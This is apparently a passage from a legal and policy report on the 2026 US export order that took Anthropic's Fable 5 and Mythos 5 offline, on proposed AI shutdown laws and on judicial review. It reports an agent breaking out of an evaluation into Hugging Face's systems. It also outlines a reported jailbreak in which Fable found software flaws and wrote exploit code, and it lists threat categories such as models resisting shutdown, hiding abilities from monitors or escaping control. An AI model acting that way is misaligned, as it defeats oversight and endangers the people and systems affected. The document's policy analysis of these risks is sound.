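In June 2026, while the European Commission was still finishing its rules on emergency measures, the US Commerce Department issued a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, about six times the Czech maximum for holding a suspect, and no judge ruled on the order in that time.

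### From launch to shutdown in three days

The two products share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have gained abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for those partners.

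Much of what is known about the following days comes from unnamed officials and company sources, but the main steps are fairly clear:

- **Tuesday 9 June:** Anthropic released both models.
- **10 June:** a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable's safety controls, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).
- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak. Jassy was on a call with them about something else, Fortune (2026) reports, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.
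- **11 to 12 June:** officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and it refused, according to a Politico report summarised by Digital Today.
- **12 June, 13:00 Eastern Time:** the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- **12 June, 17:21:** Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. It disabled both models late that day.
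- **26 June:** the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June, evening:** it lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to customers.

The company source told Axios that the government gave no further details of the threat when it set the 90-minute deadline. But NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued to officials that the flaw was limited and specific. So he knew something about the flaw, and officials may have described it without explaining why they considered it a national security threat.

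Less than two days passed between Jassy's warning and the letter, whereas Italy's data protection authority took ten days to act after the ChatGPT bug. But the officials still had time for about 24 hours of talks, and they could probably have shown a judge their evidence in that time if the law had required it.

### How a licence requirement stops a service

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

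An order of this kind imposes a licence requirement, not a formal ban. Anthropic could apply for a licence through a government website, and the department could grant one, but giving a foreign national access before then could bring criminal and civil penalties. A chip manufacturer can store a shipment while it waits for a licence, but an online service that continuously answers foreign users has to stop.

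The order also covered "deemed exports", in which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad, and the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that it would remain in force until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it. The order had no end date, no scheduled review and no role for a court.

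### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain why these two models created that risk.

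The order went much further than the regulation's list of countries, covering a Canadian office worker as well as a Russian spy. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis.

Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

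Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might reply. It could argue that access to a model is a slow way of obtaining the technology, because a competitor can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. But a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, and the export rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. According to the essay, there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly.

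Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's authority at least plausible. The rules clearly apply to a model's weights, and some of its answers might count as controlled information if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. The theory about answers fits Lutnick's letter poorly, because he restricted the models themselves and did not name any type of answer.

A judge could have considered these legal questions within days, without testing either model. If the department had no power over remote access, the judge could have lifted most of the order even if the jailbreak was dangerous. A statute written for AI holds would settle in advance what the government has the power to order, and leave the judge more time for the evidence.

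### A cyber weapon or a routine bug hunt

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted model, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the product. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

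Officials also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Such access would fit the regulation on foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. It would also justify action against Mythos 5 more clearly than against Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards and far more users.

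Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the government's standard across the industry would stop essentially all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

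Anthropic later tested the examples in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, taking Fable offline did little to hinder attackers, because they could use one of the other models.

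However, the tests came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and they covered only the reported examples. The same technique might have produced something worse against other software. A judge could have asked the government for evidence of that and asked the department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for its opinion. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

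The two sides also had no common way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easy the technique is to discover. A court could use such a scale to decide whether a hold was proportionate, though it might want one that developers had not written.

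### A lawsuit that ended before any ruling

American companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's export control decisions from that law's judicial review provisions. Courts can still consider whether an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but they have much less room to review whether its evidence justified the order.

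While Anthropic held daily talks with the government, one of its customers brought the first legal challenge. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion argued that no statute gave the government this power. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that Legion's complaint relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion also cited a law that protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders.

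The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court decided that question, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

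### What customers lost

The order left Anthropic's other models available, and Fable had been public for only three days, so most customers could go back to another model. But some had already built Fable into their products. Legion called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform" in the complaint quoted by MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and told the court that losing it threatened the viability of the business.

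The order also affected people who protect computer systems from the attacks the government feared. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Signatories of an open letter quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. A judge would need to weigh the attacks a hold might prevent against the repairs it might delay.

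The order may also have hindered Anthropic's repairs. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department did not exempt those employees for Mythos 5 until 26 June, two weeks into the order. Any law on AI holds could easily exempt people repairing the suspended system.

### The price of getting the models back

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but left the restriction on Fable in place. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Only a small group had access to Mythos 5 before the order, so the department could perhaps have approved many of those users on the first day.

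Anthropic fixed the reported jailbreak by training an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The fix supports Sacks's claim that Anthropic could do something about the flaw, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have done so in 90 minutes, or that Fable had to be offline in the meantime.

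The conditions for lifting the order went beyond this fix. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic promised to search for security problems and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious activity. Anthropic also announced it would give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

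Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, and Anthropic may have agreed to the rest anyway. But the order gave the department the same kind of leverage over Anthropic that the Italian ban had given the Garante over OpenAI. A judge could have ended the hold once the jailbreak was fixed and left the other promises to ordinary negotiation.

In the letter of 30 June, the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, and the letter did not rule out repeated holds based on the same facts.

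### Criticism of an unexplained order

The government did not publish the June order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* objected that a private order to one company left the industry and the public unable to tell what the threat was, how a developer could remove it, or whether other models would face similar limits. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so every developer would know them in advance.

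Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute feared that the order would change companies' behaviour even after it ended. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), they predicted that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make developers delay new models. Developers would have a reason to wait if they did not know what might trigger an order.

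The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the export controls as an escalation of the government's campaign against Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic spying and fully autonomous weapons. Some evidence supports this view. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. However, the government did ask OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, though it did not issue an order. OpenAI released that model only to government-approved partners on 26 June.

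BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the procedure before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he acknowledged the order had not gone through an interagency review but said the law did not require one. The decision was not one person's work, since White House and Treasury officials had also taken part in the talks with Anthropic, but none of those involved was independent of the government that issued the order.

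There is a better case for secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak could help attackers and identifying a foreign group could expose an intelligence source. Christakis accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, though it may also have been misguided or disproportionate. A closed hearing would have let a judge examine the evidence without making it public.

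Rasser, a technology policy expert, proposes an independent agency that would check a specific claim in a 72-hour emergency review. The agency could then order a temporary and proportionate remedy, such as a patch or narrower access, but would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. Its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and courts could review the result. This is close to a provisional hold with a fixed deadline, except that an agency rather than a judge would have to act within the first 72 hours. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough to test one reported exploit if the agency examined the model before release.

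### How long courts took over the Pentagon's label

Anthropic did sue over an earlier government action, and that litigation suggests how quickly American courts can respond. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that both men announced these actions on social media without citing any legal authority.

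Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each based on a different statute. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the letters arrived |
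|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California | 5 |
| 26 March | The California judge temporarily blocks the first designation | 22 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the second | 35 |
| 27 August | The California judge rules the first designation unlawful | 176 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second | 205 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, made her first ruling 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on 13 June and a court had ruled as quickly, the ruling would have come on 30 June, the day the department lifted the controls. So even a well-funded company with a strong case could have lost its product for as long as the controls lasted.

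The D.C. Circuit left the second designation in force although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges promised to work quickly and heard the case on 19 May, but took another four months to decide it. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the Defense Department reviewed and upheld its own designation while the case was pending.

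The two courts also reached opposite conclusions about the government's motives. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that officials kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which made little sense if they truly feared sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

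The different statutes explain part of this disagreement, but a law on AI holds would face the same difficulty. A judge who asks only whether officials had a reasonable fear will confirm more holds than one who asks whether that fear was their real reason for acting, so the legislature would need to specify which test judges apply as well as the deadline.

Anthropic also complained that it had no hearing before the Pentagon acted. Its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company received the formal determination behind the second designation only on 19 March, 15 days after the letter. The majority still held that the Pentagon could lawfully act at once on urgent national security grounds (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

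On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By then, the second designation had been in force for more than eight months.

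## American proposals of 2026: shut down first or ask a court first

The June order against Anthropic relied on export rules that were not written with AI models in mind. Since then, members of Congress, California and Anthropic have proposed laws that would give officials explicit power to stop a dangerous model. They disagree mainly about whether a judge should rule before or after the model goes offline.

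The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a US House bill, dates from 23 July. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from the same month, would give the power to the Commerce Department. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. California released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, and three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the next day.

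| Proposal | Who orders the stop | What they must show | When a judge is involved | Time limit on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident has occurred | Afterwards, if the firm asks | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary case that catastrophe is imminent | Afterwards, if the firm asks | 45 days, then the order expires |
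| California report | The state | An emergency | Afterwards | None in the governor's summary |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Commerce Secretary | A serious and immediate danger | Not explained in the sponsors' announcement | Not explained in the sponsors' announcement |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before the stop | None in press reports |

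### The AI Kill Switch Act: no judge and no end date

Under the US House bill, the Homeland Security Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include large-scale deaths or damage, a loss of control, interference with an instruction to shut a model down, and a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system.

The definition of a loss of control is broad enough to cover any model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so a model that ignored an instruction in a power station might qualify even if nothing broke. But a newly discovered jailbreak that nobody had used would probably not be enough, because something must already have happened. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) described the power more broadly than the bill does, as covering any system judged capable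 of "catastrophic harm".

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke a model to find its flaws. Days before the bill, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the bill might not cover a similar incident. The Secretary could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and a court would have to decide what that phrase means.

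After an incident, the Secretary may order any action proportionate to it, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down. The firm must tell its users about the order as far as practicable, and the Secretary must report to Congress. The bill sets no end date for the order and does not require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed.

Suppose a firm receives an order at noon on a Monday. It has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary has not replied by noon the following Monday, the bill treats the silence as a refusal, so inaction favours the authority, as it does with the EU's provisional bans. By then the model has been offline for a week, and nobody outside the executive has had to examine the evidence.

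Under the bill, only the firm that received the order can challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, so a hospital that had lost the model could not. The court has no deadline for ruling, and it took more than six months to decide on the Pentagon's label for Anthropic. A firm that disobeys the order while waiting for a ruling faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

### California: immediate shutdowns and slower corrections

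In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state officials whether the law should require a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and have independent organisations regularly check that it worked. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the officials until 16 November to make recommendations. In their report, the officials went further than the question, recommending that the state require companies to prepare for a shutdown and also have its own power to order one.

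Under the report's proposal, a shutdown order would be reserved for emergencies, take effect immediately and remain in force while a court reviewed it. A developer could contest other, less urgent corrective orders before they became binding. German law similarly treats detention without a judge's prior order as an exception for urgent cases.

However, the most severe order would get the least scrutiny beforehand. Suppose a model starts helping people attack hospitals' computers, and switching off its ability to run code would stop the attacks. If the state had to hear from the developer before switching off this one function, an official in a hurry would have a reason to shut down the whole model instead. California could avoid this by letting narrower emergency orders take effect immediately too.

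The California governor's summary of the recommendations mentions no deadline for the court's review. Without one, a shutdown that stays in force "pending review" could last as long as the lawsuit. A shutdown order could also affect many people outside the state, because a developer told to stop running a model would stop it for users everywhere. According to the executive order, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies.

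### FRONTIER and SAFE: the Commerce Department's emergency powers

The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a provisional hold with a fixed limit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model on a preliminary determination that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

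The Secretary would first have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. To continue the hold, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order. The final order would expire after another 90 days and could be renewed only on a "fresh finding". The order would have to state what the developer must do to end it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer had done so or the risk had passed.

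These rules would have removed several faults of the June order, which had no end date and no published conditions. The developer could also ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. But that hearing would be before an agency, and a judge would see the case only if the developer sued in the federal trial court in Washington. A model could be off for 45 days without a judge's ruling, which is 15 times the Czech maximum for holding a suspect. The term "fresh finding" is also ambiguous, because the Secretary might satisfy it by looking again at the same facts, which would allow successive holds.

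Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. It would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage them from using export controls to stop a model in an emergency, though they could still do so if they gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

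The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors promise due process but do not specify in the announcement whether that includes a judge.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the emergency power would begin almost immediately, while most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. The Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, but if their work starts with the later provisions, the first emergency orders would rely on weaker evidence. Early review by a judge would be especially useful during those 18 months.

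### Anthropic's draft: ask a judge first

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before blocking a model's release or use, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would make the decision and that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft.

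The thresholds in Anthropic's draft are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that a judge, rather than the Commerce Secretary, has to be convinced before a model is stopped. Anthropic had an obvious interest in requiring a judge, having lost Fable 5 for 18 days on a department's decision alone. But its draft would allow a judge to stop a model before any incident, which the Homeland Security Secretary could not do under the AI Kill Switch Act. If testers found that an apparently well-behaved model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the model might be stopped sooner under Anthropic's draft than under the AI Kill Switch Act.

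### How a temporary restraining order works

A regulator that must go to court first does not necessarily have to wait for a trial, because American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order, a short-term order to prevent harm until the judge can hold a proper hearing. Unless Anthropic's draft replaced the ordinary court rules, the Commerce Department could ask for one on the day it filed its petition.

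The judge normally considers how likely the applicant is to win and whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. The department would therefore have to show that it was likely to prove an imminent catastrophic risk, rather than prove it conclusively that day.

In an emergency, the judge can issue the order without hearing the other side. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions:

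1. The applicant must present specific facts in a sworn document, showing that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard.
2. The applicant's lawyer must certify in writing what they did to notify the other side, or why they should not have to.
3. The order must state the hour it was issued, the harm it is meant to prevent and why the judge did not wait.
4. It expires at the time the judge sets, which can be no more than 14 days away. The judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause, and for longer if the restrained party agrees.
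5. The judge must hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction, a longer order that can last until the end of the case, at the earliest possible time. The restrained party can ask to end the temporary order sooner on two days' notice.

This procedure has nearly every part of a provisional hold with a judge's deadline, except that a judge, not the regulator, makes the first decision. The order lapses if the court does nothing. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974), the Supreme Court agreed with an appeals court that a union was not in contempt when it went on strike months after a judge had issued such an order. A judge's refusal to cancel the order did not extend it past the time limit.

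The two 14-day periods total 28 days, ten more than Fable 5 was offline, so a restraining order could have kept the model off for just as long. But an official would have had to swear to the facts at the start, and a judge would have needed a good reason to extend the order past the fourteenth day. The government does not have to post the security that private applicants must normally provide to cover losses from a wrongful order, so a developer that won its case might still have no way to recover its lost revenue.

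Courts can act quickly. On 5 January 2026 the federal government froze childcare and family assistance funding for five states. California sued on 8 January and obtained a restraining order the next day, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report 2026* (2026). The order protected payments rather than stopping a dangerous product, so the case is a better guide to the courts' speed than to how they would judge technical evidence.

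A better example of dangerous information comes from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government obtained a restraining order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March, then dropped the case that September after another publication had printed similar material. Although the judge acted before publication, the restraint lasted about six months, so the quick first ruling did not guarantee that the case would be resolved quickly.

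### The free-speech objection

People use language models to read, write and ask questions. If an official can switch one off without a judge's approval, a developer or user could argue that the official is acting as a censor. In constitutional cases, American courts are particularly suspicious of "prior restraints", which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the leading case on how quickly a censor must go to court. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a state board before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because of the board's procedure.

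If the board rejected a film, the cinema had to go to court itself and could not show the film while it waited. Nothing guaranteed a quick ruling. In the only reported case that gave the length of an appeal, the first court decision took four months and final approval took six. The Supreme Court reasoned that an official whose job is to censor may care less about free speech than an independent court would. If going to court is too slow or costly, the official's decision becomes final in practice.

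The Court therefore required three safeguards. First, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Second, the censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation. Third, a judge must make a final decision promptly. The Court pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. That law provided for a hearing within a day of the parties setting out their dispute and a ruling within two days of the hearing's end.

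This is automatic review with deadlines for both the authority and the judge, as in the Czech custody rules. If *Freedman* applied to AI models, the *AI Kill Switch Act* would fail its test, because the firm has to go to court and the judge has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act's July version would do better, since its orders expire and the Secretary has the burden of proof at the agency's hearing, but the developer would still have to sue. Anthropic's draft requires the government both to sue and to prove its case. A licensing law would also have to meet the test, because an unapproved model, like an unapproved film, stays off the market.

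The rule about preserving the existing situation is harder to apply. Holding back an unseen film for a few days preserves the existing situation, but ordering a deployed model to stop changes it before any judge has ruled. On a strict reading, *Freedman* would therefore require a judge to rule before a deployed model is shut down, even if the deadline for review were only hours away.

A later case suggests more flexibility. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), customs officers had seized pictures they considered obscene from a traveller's luggage. The law set no deadlines, but the Supreme Court upheld it by interpreting it to include them. The government had 14 days from the seizure to go to court, and the trial court then had 60 days to decide. Officials could act first if they then brought the case to a judge themselves. A 72-hour limit on holding an AI model would be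 much shorter, but the law would also need a deadline for the final decision.

### Stopping conduct or stopping speech

The government's best reply is that a shutdown order targets what a model does. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure order did not restrict speech, even though it would also stop the shop selling books, because the prostitution was the reason for it. By the same reasoning, shutting down an AI agent because it is breaking into a bank's computers would not restrict speech, even if the order also stopped the agent from producing text.

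The bookshop later won in New York's highest court under the state constitution. The court required officials to show that closing the shop was no broader than necessary, since they might have dealt with the prostitution by arresting the people involved. State law can therefore give more protection than federal law, and California would need to consider this before adopting the shutdown power in its report.

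The distinction between conduct and speech works well for a model that resists shutdown or copies its own weights, but less well for a chatbot that answers a question about explosives, because the danger there comes from what the answer tells the reader. The June order fell between these cases because Fable 5 had found software flaws and written code that exploited one of them, and code can both explain an idea and carry out an attack.

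The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a government licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was unlawful because it lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

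Bernstein wrote his code partly for other scientists to read, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way, and no person writes each of its answers. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. But the judge let the chatbot's developer rely on its users' right to receive speech. A court might therefore protect a model's users even if it decided that the model was not a speaker.

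If judges treat shutdown orders as neutral safety measures, they may not require *Freedman*'s procedure. The Supreme Court refused to apply that procedure to ordinary park permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) because the city was not judging what people planned to say. Congress may therefore be constitutionally free to provide review only when someone applies for it. A law with automatic review would have a much better chance of surviving, however the courts decided the speech question.

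### The case against waiting for a judge

Safety advocates object that Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft left him "viscerally angry". Hashim argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because a model would be much harder to block and outside evaluators would not need a licence. An AI system can operate at all hours and much faster than a court. If it is attacking hospitals or copying itself onto other computers, a delay of even a few hours could matter, and a later court order could not undo the damage.

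Defenders of court-first rules can point to restraining orders, which judges can issue within hours and without hearing the developer. The reporting deadlines in these bills are longer. Anthropic's draft and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would both give an outside evaluator who found an imminent risk 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act* would also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the department, though they would have to tell the police within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Shortening these deadlines could save more time than allowing a shutdown before a judge approves it.

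The advocates' objection about evidence is harder to answer. Developers hold most of the information about their models' dangers. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do (ARI, 2026). A department without access to a company's information may have reason to be alarmed but be unable to prove that 50 people are in imminent danger.

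This is mainly an argument for a lower standard of proof at the first hearing and for access to the company's records. A judge who applied something like the reasonable suspicion required for an arrest could stop a model on limited evidence, but a regulator that had to prove an imminent catastrophe would be slow to act even without a judge. Congress could require a well-founded suspicion at first and stronger evidence as the hold went on, as courts do with detention.

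Some emergencies would still be too fast for any court, and in those the regulator needs to be able to act alone. Such cases are probably rare, since even the June order followed about 24 hours of talks.

### The case against trusting officials

Civil-liberties groups worry about who would use the power and why. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit in the 1990s, saw the June order as retaliation against Anthropic. Judge Lin had already reached the same conclusion about the Pentagon's label. Stan raised this concern about the *AI Kill Switch Act*, under which the Trump administration would decide when to shut a model down.

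An official's order can do a lot of harm that a judge cannot undo by cancelling it months later. A developer could lose customers during an important product launch, or people could lose a source of information in the week before an election. The threat of an order alone may be enough to make a developer change how its model answers political questions.

Supporters of order-first rules can reply that officials already have ways to stop a model, as the June order showed, and that these have fewer safeguards than the new bills. If Congress gave officials no emergency power, they might keep using export controls. The FRONTIER Act would at least make them explain the order, limit how long it lasts and tell Congress about it. Those requirements would be an improvement, but they don't justify making an independent judge wait for the developer to sue.

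Judges are not a complete protection either. The judge in *The Progressive*'s case stopped the article even though the magazine argued that its information was already public. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and may do so even more when they have a few hours to read a technical report. A hearing does reliably force officials to state their reasons and put their evidence on record, which makes a pretext harder to maintain.

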